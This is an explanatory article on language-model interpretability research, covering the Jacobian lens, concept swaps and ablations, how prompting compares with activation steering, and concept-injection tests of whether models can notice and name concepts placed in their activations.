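All these layer boundaries come from the J-lens, and a flaw in the lens could have produced them. One experiment in the same study avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-m)\,x_B + m\,x_A$, which no real text could produce. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $m$ from 0 to 1.

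At each layer they measured how far the activation $h_m$ had moved from the one for pure B, $h_0$, towards the one for pure A, $h_1$:

$$s = \frac{(h_m - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert^2}$$

In the early layers, $s$ roughly followed the mixture, so an input that was 30% France and 70% China gave a value near 0.3. From about 38% of the depth, $s$ stayed close to 0 or 1 for most mixtures and jumped between them at a threshold, which means the model now represented mainly one country instead of a blend. The J-lens starts to give readable output at about the same depth.

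The agreement is good evidence that something changes around the 38% mark, but the change is gradual and the mark is a convenient label for it. The range of mixtures over which $s$ climbs from 10% to 90% shrinks steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth. For the most ambiguous mixtures, the part of the activation outside J-space had often still not settled halfway through the model.

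If the layers treat an added concept in the same way, they may process a half-strength concept as either fully present or absent. That could be part of why only a narrow range of steering strengths is useful, although this experiment mixed input embeddings and did not test steering vectors.

### Evidence from other methods

Researchers were interested in the middle layers before the J-lens. According to Ostrow and colleagues, Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens in 2024 to show that multilingual models pass through English-like content before they produce another language. Many researchers took this as a sign that the middle layers hold meanings independent of any particular language. The J-lens gives a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 has to name the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the J-lens shows the English word "big" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer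 and the word "Chinese".

Nanda suggests that some of this may happen simply because English tokens have longer unembedding vectors, which would put them at the top of any such list. The content could then be language-neutral or a mixture of languages.

Steering studies give less clear evidence. Robertson and colleagues found that the best layers for steering the Golden Gate concept were at 55% of the depth in Gemma 3 27B and at 92%, the end of Claude's band, in Gemma 2 2B. Other well-known results, such as those of Templeton and colleagues, provide little evidence about depth because the researchers steered at only one layer.

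The arithmetic example is a cleaner check because Gurnee and colleagues also estimated directions for its intermediate numbers without the J-lens, using average differences in activations. Nanda observes that interventions with these directions worked in the same bands of layers.

### Do open models have the same bands?

Nanda did the most careful replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic had asked for the review, but Nanda leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, a competitor. The team computed the J-lens from only 25 passages. They compared the layers by the geometry of their J-lens directions, as Gurnee and colleagues had done for Claude, and found similar blocks with blurrier edges. To Nanda, the middle looked like two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five bands in the whole model.

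In their other experiments, the lens recovered hidden intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, but the poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate. Nanda thinks a weaker model or a mistake in the experiments may be the reason. Nanda still accepts the main claim, that models store intermediate results in a shared internal format that the J-lens can partly read, but has doubts about the finer claims on that format's structure.

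*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) includes an example from the same model. At layer 42 of 64, on a text about the thud of a boot hitting a ball, the J-lens gives "football" 54% and "soccer" 23%. The logit lens gives fragments such as an opening bracket, all with probabilities near zero. This is a single case, but it shows how much a lens's output can depend on the correction between layers.

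In *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that open models show no clear three-part structure, even when analyzed with Anthropic's own code. Nanda's blurry bands partly support this objection. Gurnee and colleagues concede that some models change more gradually, and that sampling only 25 layers made the boundaries look sharper than they are. Elie reports three blocks in Qwen3-1.7B in *J-space, open models*, but this is weak evidence because an AI model ran the experiments almost on its own and Elie disclaims any expertise.

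*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and found the logit lens better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse at that task through most of Claude's layers, but they don't count this as a fault because the J-lens is meant to find the concepts a model is using before it produces a word. A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the output and does so best of the three, yet it recovered the fewest intermediate concepts in their tests. The GPT-2 post also found the J-lens worse at predicting the few tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain by the J-lens's purpose. However, the post used at most 150 passages and two small models on which the logit lens works unusually well, and it did not test for intermediate concepts.

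Further checks are easy to run. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens made from even ten passages beats the logit lens, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets anyone try the method on Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. The evidence so far supports a middle region with readable, abstract content in several large models, but not fixed boundaries at 38% and 92%.

### Can a push work earlier?

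Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell whether the first third of the model lacks such content or holds it in a form that the J-lens fails to read. The second possibility is realistic, because many layers separate these early layers from the output, and the model may process the same early direction differently in different texts. The direction's effects would then largely cancel in the average. The lens can read some early content, however, since an unmixed country name appeared in it after a few layers in the experiment with countries. The mixtures of country names don't settle the question, because the early layers may represent both France and China before the mixture is resolved to one of them.

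A vector added before the band can also steer a model. In Qwen3-8B, a very large push along one neuron's output vector in layer 7 of 36 made the model call itself a smallpox virus. That layer is 19% of the way through the model, well before the band begins in Claude. Qwen3-8B may have its bands elsewhere, but the result wouldn't contradict the case for acting on the middle layers even if the bands matched exactly. The band is where the J-lens can read content, and a vector added earlier still reaches every later layer. Those layers can build a concept from it, much as they build one from the words of a prompt, which also enter the model before the band.

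Changes made in earlier layers may have longer-lasting effects. In Elie's measurements on six open models, a small change in the deepest layers mostly affected the current token, and only 3 to 6% of that effect carried over to the next one. The effects of changes in the early layers faded most slowly across tokens, with the middle layers in between. The source's quality is a reason for caution, but the result fits how the models are built, since attention in all the later layers can pass an early change on to other positions. Experimenters can also compensate for fast fading by adding the vector at every position, as many studies do.

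The reasons for acting on the middle layers are mostly practical. A vector added at an early layer has to resemble something the lower layers can process, and one added at a late layer can do little more than make certain words more likely. In the middle layers, a concept direction can still influence what the model computes before it chooses a token. The best layer varies with the model and the concept, so someone looking for a "bridge" direction should try a range of layers, fitting a new direction and strength at each layer before ruling that layer out.

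## Is the text driven by internal patterns or by tokens?

The popular claim that a language model's text comes from patterns in an internal space, and that tokens only express those patterns, can mean three things. One is that the model computes each next token from vectors. This is true of every transformer, because the unembedding turns the final vector into scores for the next token. It is true even of a transformer with no layers, so we can't learn anything about concepts from it.

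The claim can also mean that a model uses concepts it never writes, such as "spider" when answering a question about an animal that spins webs. Researchers can test this, and there is good evidence for it, at least in some large models. Or the claim can mean that tokens are only output and don't affect the text that follows, which is wrong.

### Exchanging one concept for another

The J-lens could find "spider" even if the concept were a by-product and the model got the number of legs in some other way. To test whether the model uses the concept, Gurnee and colleagues changed it and checked whether the answer changed too. Their coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. Ordinary steering towards "ant" is poorly suited to this test because it leaves "spider" in place and the experimenter has to guess the strength.

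Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" at some layer. The first step finds the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ for which $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ comes as close as possible to the activation $h$. The second step exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of $h$ alone:

$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The right-hand side shows that a swap is a kind of steering. It adds the difference between the two directions, at a strength that depends on how much of each concept the activation already contains.

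Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3, 0, 2). The best fit is 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant". The swap replaces the 3 units of "spider" with 3 units of "ant" by adding 3 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0), which gives (1.8, 2.4, 2). The third number, which is unrelated to either animal, is still 2. A plain dot product would have given "ant" a score of 1.8 before the swap, only because the two directions overlap.

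Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the internal pattern for "spider" for the one for "ant" at every token position, the top answer became "6". Neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer.

Swaps also worked across languages. The model answers "big" in Chinese when asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", it answered with the Chinese word for "long" instead.

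In another test, the model had to choose between A and B after reading that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad. At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these two concepts reversed the choice in both versions. Nanda found this example particularly hard to explain away, because predicting the next token alone would not require representing "repeat" or "switch" at that full stop.

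To test this beyond single cases, Gurnee and colleagues took 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step and replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Could the swap be smuggling in the answer?

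A swap might succeed without the model reasoning from ants to legs. The direction for "ant" could contain a little of the direction for "6", so the swap would push the answer directly. Nanda describes a subtler possibility. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might add "is a capital" to a general direction for Frenchness and get "Paris" without first identifying the country.

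To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate concept and the final answer separately, at different depths. If the first swap worked only because it contained some of the answer, both should take effect in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the first swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. Nanda adds that in the layers between the two steps, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, which we would not expect if the swaps worked through a shared Frenchness direction. The model apparently uses "spider" to look up the number of legs, and before that lookup there is no "8" to replace.

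The evidence from open models is weaker. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swaps between languages worked, but on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related, but the hidden-answer explanation has not been ruled out for that model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tried a related swap on Ouro-2.6B, a small model that runs through the same layers several times, and redirected the answer on 26 of 90 two-step prompts.

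### One edit, several questions

If the model uses the concept "France" flexibly, the same edit to it should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues used the same edit to replace "France" with "China" in several prompts. The model's answer for the capital changed to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, concludes that all the answers draw on one representation of the country, because editing one of several copies could have changed only one answer.

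The method is less reliable than that example suggests. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and twelve swaps per kind. Of the 192 swaps, 76 (about 40%) made the expected answer rank first. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Most of the failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present before the swap. This may be because a small $c_s$ in the formula leaves a small difference $c_s - c_t$, so the swap changes very little. The implication for number words is unclear. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens directions for the words.

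### Planned rhymes

Rhyming poetry offers a way to test whether a word the model has not yet written can affect the words before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of this second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" internally changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

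A model could also end a line on a rhyme by improvising, picking the word only when it is due. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers suppressed the features for the planned word and injected those for another. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break before the rhyming line, several tokens before the rhyme.

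Many open models seem to rhyme differently. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. A linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced activations to see which ones affected the ending, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In that model, the influence moved from the first line's rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The other models relied throughout on the first line's rhyme word, which is already in the text ("night" in the soldier couplet).

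*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found further signs of planning in Qwen3. It steered features for rhymes and measured how soon the new text departed from the original. The words before the rhyme changed more than they do from ordinary random sampling in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. This need not contradict Ma and Rui, because the rhyme features could affect the line from a position other than the line break. For now, the best evidence of a plan stored ahead of the line comes from Claude models and Gemma 3 27B.

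### What a swap leaves unchanged

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. Across different tasks, they replaced the language in the activations at the question's tokens, for example "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

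The J-lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so a concept can be present in J-space without affecting what the model does. However, the swap did not change the activations at the passage's tokens, so attention heads could still read Spanish from them. This is easy when the model is continuing a text, since every word of the passage is in Spanish.

A second experiment covered every position. It used text with lines of a fixed width, which a model can continue correctly only if it keeps track of how many characters fit on a line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text, it put line breaks in about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, the J-lens did show numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When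 the model was asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

The model therefore represents the line length in all three tasks, but as a number word only when the question calls for one. Swapping J-lens directions can't change a quantity that the model represents in another form. So for the bridge device, a direction that makes a model name or describe a bridge may not affect everything the model does with bridges.

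### Removing what is in J-space

Besides swapping single concepts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main contents of J-space. At each position, across a range of middle layers, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and deleted the activation's component along each. They left in the directions for the ten tokens that the unaltered model was most likely to write next, because deleting those could simply stop the model from giving its answer.

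The strongest version of this ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step factual questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It changed most next-word predictions on ordinary text far less. The predictions that did change usually depended on something implied by the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the historical setting of a speech. In those cases, the model produced a fluent but generic continuation.

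Across 14 tasks, the results were mixed:

| Little or no loss, even at full strength | Worse than the intact, smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Judging sentiment | Summaries and translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
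| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

The model could still do classification tasks, and it could still recall facts when it chose from a list. It did worse on trivia questions, although many of them also ask for a single fact, so the difference isn't simply between recall and reasoning. Tasks may be easier to disrupt when the model has to produce an answer rather than recognise one.

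*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares removing active J-lens directions with removing randomly chosen ones, as a control, in a version of Ouro-2.6B trained to reason. Removing the active directions during the second pass through the layers left 4 of 38 answers (11%) intact, while removing random ones left 87% intact. The damage therefore depends on which J-lens directions are removed.

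Even so, J-space doesn't hold everything that affects a decision. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a decision task in which Llama 3.1 8B accepted in about 47% of cases. Replacing the whole activation at the deciding position in layers 19 to 30 with one from a contrasting case reduced the acceptance rate to zero. Replacing only the J-space part left the rate between 45% and 47%, whether that part contained 5 directions or 200, while replacing only the remainder reduced it to zero. The decision therefore depended on an internal pattern that the J-lens missed. This supports the broad claim that models use content they haven't written down, but it is evidence against equating that content with J-space.

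### Written words as part of the computation

Tokens are inputs to the model as well as outputs, so they affect the text that follows. Suppose the model gives "bridge" a 60% chance and "tunnel" 40%. The sampling program draws one, which becomes the model's next input, and the rest of the text can differ depending on which word it drew. The activations before the draw can't explain that difference, because they are the same in either case.

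Writing tokens also lets a model carry out calculations that have too many steps for one pass through its layers. Information also passes between positions through attention, but a head in layer 5 can read only what earlier positions contained after layer 4. If a result first appears in layer 30, the early layers at later positions can't use it until the model writes it down, which makes it available from the first layer.

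Claude Opus 4.5 was still computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in its final layers, so it could run out of layers on a sum with many more steps. If the model writes "21" first, it can start from that result at the next position. However, a token carries little information. One choice from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, while the residual stream holds 768 numbers at each position.

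In the ablation experiment, which removed the contents of Sonnet 4.5's J-space, the model did much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the written steps holding what the model would otherwise have to keep in J-space. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) similarly describes written reasoning as hidden computation turned into a sequence of tokens that later passes can reuse, though they may also not use them. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that even meaningless filler such as a row of dots can raise accuracy, so part of the benefit of written reasoning comes from having extra positions to compute in.

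Changing the written reasoning is a more direct test. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied models that look at images, write some reasoning and then decide how to move. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed text, while keeping the images, instructions and weights the same, made performance collapse. Because the models might have copied a phrase such as "turn right" from that text, a second test altered only the conclusion of the models' own reasoning. Performance fell by a similar amount. The altered text still contained direction words, so copying remains possible, but a model that copies from its own text is also using tokens as input.

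However, models don't always follow the text in their context. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) inserted wrong continuations into models' reasoning on logic problems and let them write a paragraph of their own between insertions. The accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 95.0% with one insertion and 88.1% with five, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus stayed between about 96% and 98%. Both models evidently recovered from most of the errors. Later computation uses the written tokens as evidence, along with everything else, including the original question.

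### Do prompts and steering do the same thing?

Tokens and internal patterns may not be rival causes of the text. A prompt influences the model through tokens, while a steering vector changes its activations directly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that both change how strongly the model favours a concept. In their account, examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, and steering changes the probability the model assigns to it before any evidence.

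Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a certain statement, each with the answer that a particular persona would give. They then measured the probability $p$ that the model answered a new question as that persona would. With $N$ examples and a steering strength of $\alpha$, their formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,\alpha + \gamma N^{\kappa}$$

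The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when $p$ is 50%. Here $b$ is the log-odds without examples or steering, $a$ and $\gamma$ measure their effects, and $\kappa$ is below 1 because each further example has a slightly smaller effect.

With the made-up values $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, four examples give log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%, and it takes 16 examples to reach 50%. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, four examples are enough to reach 50%, so the steering vector has the same effect as twelve more examples. With 16 examples, the same steering raises the probability to 88%. The effect on $p$ is largest near 50%, so a modest amount of steering can have little visible effect in one context and a large effect in another.

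Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to results at some steering strengths and used them to predict the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. They found similar patterns for an interest in science or music, and in a task where the labels for positive and negative news had new meanings.

The formula holds only within a range of steering strengths, and steering usually worked in just one layer or a few. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The fit also applies to averages over many questions and to concepts with only two outcomes. It shows that examples and steering can substitute for each other in their effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that they change the same thing inside the model, because two separate influences on the score of "yes" would also add up in the log-odds.

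### How a prompt changes the activations

To see what a prompt does inside the model, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with two different prompts. One prompt might ask for the topic of a story and the other for the emotion it expresses. They then looked for a single rule that turns the activations under the first prompt into those under the second, and tried rules of increasing flexibility. The simplest adds the same vector to every activation, $x \mapsto x + b$, which is ordinary steering. A more flexible one, an affine map, can also rotate, stretch and mix the dimensions:

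$$x \mapsto b + (x - a)M$$

Adding a vector accounted for the largest share of the change in the six models tested, especially in early layers. But adding the same vector to every activation can't change the distances between them. Suppose a happy and a sad story about the same career have the activations (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), where the second number represents emotion. Adding any vector to both leaves them 0.2 apart. An affine map can multiply the second number by ten, which puts them 2 apart and makes them easy for later layers to distinguish.

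Cheng and Kriegeskorte then replaced a single layer's activation at the end of the first prompt with the transformed one and let the model continue. Adding a vector moved the answers towards those the second prompt would produce. The affine map came closer, and was the first to nearly reproduce how the second prompt arranges the texts by emotion or another requested property. A more flexible, non-linear rule improved little on it. So a prompt does something like steering, but it also brings out differences between inputs that are relevant to the question.

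According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a prompt also affects some tokens much more than others, while most steering methods apply a constant strength at every token they change. The paper therefore trains a steering method to imitate the activations of a prompted model, with a separate strength for each token. Varying the strength in CLAS helped with translation and step-by-step reasoning, perhaps for the same reason.

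### Internal patterns named after tokens

Most of the evidence here for unwritten concepts comes from J-lens directions, each of which corresponds to a token in the vocabulary. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the J-lens mathematically as an expectation about future output, consisting mostly of near-term predictions that involve few concepts. The swap changes a disposition to write "spider", even when the word never appears in the text.

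It isn't obvious why a model would store its intermediate results this way. Nanda's explanation is that having one direction for "basketball" is useful because many parts of the network can read it. Some of those parts help write the word, so training tends to pull the shared direction towards the one that produces it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models tend to use this format because they can act only by writing tokens, and mostly receive tokens as well. They predict that a model that also generates images might develop a visual counterpart.

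The model's vocabulary limits what the J-lens can find. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate tokens that the reader has to combine, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's team found these tokens active on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made the model miss wordplay more often, though the team calls these results preliminary. A model without such tokens could have the same concept, but the J-lens would have no single token for it.

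## Can a model notice a concept put into its activations?

A model steered towards "bridge" will write about bridges, but it may be unable to detect the interference. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test for this in 2025. The experimenter adds a concept to the model's activations during a conversation and asks the model whether it detects anything. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the method to neurosurgery.

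Correctly reporting an injected concept might be a basic form of introspection, the ability to observe one's own thoughts. Researchers disagree about what introspection is even in people, and some regard it as an illusion. Asking a model about its thoughts reveals little, because it can imitate the many descriptions of human thoughts in its training text. If experimenters inject a concept first, they at least know what the correct answer is.

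### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. To get a vector for a word $c$, Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" that word, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for a set $W$ of other words:

$$v_c = h_\ell(c) - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} h_\ell(w)$$

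In a new conversation, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials. The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey adds $v_c$ at one layer, from the line break before this question to the end of the answer.

A second model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and affirmative, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a steered model could succeed by writing "bridge" and then inferring the injection from its own text.

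Lindsey also wanted to rule out the possibility that a model names the concept only because the vector makes that word more likely. If asked "What are you thinking about?", a model steered towards "bridge" could begin "I am thinking about" and then write "bridge" for that reason alone. Asking whether there is an injected thought makes this explanation less plausible, because a vector for "bridge" would not obviously make the word "yes" more likely.

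Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models in the test, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The other seven did worse, and the more capable ones among them were not consistently better. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have no false alarms in 100 trials only about 5% of the time, so the true rates are probably below 3%.

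For Opus 4.1, the best layer for noticing an injected concept was about two thirds of the way through the model. Injections in later layers could make it write the concept's word without reporting an injection, or report one only after writing the word. After one of these injections, it denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

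Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually did not report weaker injections, and stronger ones could take over its answer. For example, an injection of "vegetables" made the model write that fruits and vegetables were good for it. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The vectors come from activations that text produced, so an injection might make the model misread its input. Lindsey tested this by injecting a word's vector while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could both copy the sentence exactly and say which word they were "thinking" about, at rates well above chance.

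In another experiment, Lindsey replaced the model's answer with a random word such as "bread" and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for saying it. Injecting "bread" after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with what its earlier activations were preparing it to say. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model and failed at the layer that was best for detecting injections, which suggests that the two abilities use separate mechanisms.

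### How an open model detects an injection

Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues studied how models detect injected concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They tested 500 concepts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, injecting them at layer 37 of 62. At a strength of 2, the model detected 10.8% of injections and also named the concept in 4.6% of trials. At a strength of 4, it detected about 39%. It never reported an injection when there was none.

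The base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, also answered yes to about 40% of injections. But it answered yes in 42% of trials without an injection, so it was not detecting the injections. Lindsey had found the same problem in Claude's base models.

To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, from successive stages of its training. Fine-tuning on example answers left many false alarms. They almost disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other. The researchers then varied this training themselves:

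| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on the fine-tuned model | +14.4 points |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 points |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The subject of the answer pairs mattered little, since training on any single subject produced some ability to detect injections. The researchers don't know why preference training has this effect. In Gemma, the trained and base models answer yes about equally often when a concept is injected, but they differ greatly when none is. Training seems to have made the model reliably answer no unless an injection overrides that response.

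The mechanism they propose fits this. They studied Gemma's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate what a block computes. Some features, which they call gates, push the model towards "No" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Other features, called evidence carriers, sit mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to a particular kind of change in the activations and suppresses the gates. In simplified form, if $v$ is the injected vector and $\alpha$ its strength, a gate's activation is

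$$g = \max\left(0,\; g_0 - \sum_i c_i \max(0,\; u_i \cdot \alpha v)\right)$$

Here $g_0$ is the gate's normal activation, $u_i$ is the direction carrier $i$ responds to, and $c_i$ is how strongly that carrier suppresses the gate. The model can answer yes once $g$ is low enough.

In this scheme, a vector and its opposite can both trigger the detector because different carriers respond to each. A detector that measured the activation along one fixed direction would give $v$ and $-v$ opposite scores, so it could not detect both. Macar and colleagues tested this by injecting A minus B and then B minus A for pairs of concepts. Among concepts the model detected well, it detected both versions for 23.3% of pairs, so a single "yes" direction can't fully explain detection.

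When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming separately by starting the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model then named the right concept 57.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% when the gates were reset. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore depend largely on different parts of the model. The evidence for the carriers is less direct because there are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

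Macar and colleagues improved detection by training a single vector on 400 concepts and adding it permanently at one layer of the model. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They take this as a sign that the model has an ability it normally fails to use.

But good performance on this task may not be strong evidence of self-knowledge in general. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and name the concept with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone helped little with naming, and neither kind of training helped much with controlling a concept internally.

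### A concept that stays silent until the model is asked

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with J-lens directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They first noticed that when they made the model claim to have detected an injected thought without having injected one, it was most likely to name "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" as the model read the comma after "If so" in the question. They suspected that the model's answer came partly from what J-space had held at that point.

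They therefore injected single J-lens directions while the model read the user's message, and did not alter the activations while it answered. The model named the injected concept in most trials. Injecting "lightning", for example, had a strong effect only at the point where the model had to say what the thought was about, and did not make the word appear at the start of the answer.

This is better evidence than ordinary steering that a concept can be available to a model without forcing the model to write about it. But it tests naming more than detection, because the researchers measured the effect when the model was about to name a thought. The "elephant" result shows that the model can name a thought at that point even when nothing has been injected.

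The researchers asked which part of a concept's representation lets the model report the concept. They built concept vectors as Lindsey had and split each into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. After they scaled both parts to the same length, injecting the J-space part produced reports nearly as often as injecting a pure J-lens direction. Injecting the remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength. When the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the relevant J-lens amounts in later layers, injecting it had almost no effect.

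The same pattern appeared when the model had to think of an item in a category and then name it. When asked for a sport, Sonnet 4.5 thought of soccer, but it said "Rugby" after soccer was swapped for rugby in its activations. Across 14 categories, swapping J-lens directions brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept vectors did so in 59% of trials, and swapping only the remainder did so in 5%.

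Models can also put concepts into J-space when told to. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept less prominent than telling the model to think about it, but more prominent than not mentioning it. Lindsey found a similar pattern in most Claude models using a different measure.

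### Could the vector simply make the model say yes?

Two experiments cast doubt on the explanation that an injected vector just makes the model more likely to talk about bridges, and that claiming to detect a thought about bridges is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention bridges either way, but it still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection and penalised naming any concept, and the models still detected some injections without false alarms.

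A general shift towards "yes" is harder to rule out. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a shift. For example, if the log-odds of "yes" are −5 for the injection question and −10 for a question whose answer is obviously "no", a vector that adds 4 to both raises the chance of "yes" from 0.7% to 27% on the injection question, but only from 0.005% to 0.2% on the obvious one. An experimenter would see a large effect on the first question and none on the second, even though the vector shifted the log-odds of both equally.

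Directly measuring the scores of "yes" and "no" avoids this problem. According to Macar and colleagues, Godet did this in the open model Mistral-22B and found a similar shift for the injection question and for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" *Introspection or entropy?* makes the same comparison in other open models and concludes that they are not introspecting. However, Godet later found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task that didn't involve answering yes or no, which a bias towards "yes" can't explain.

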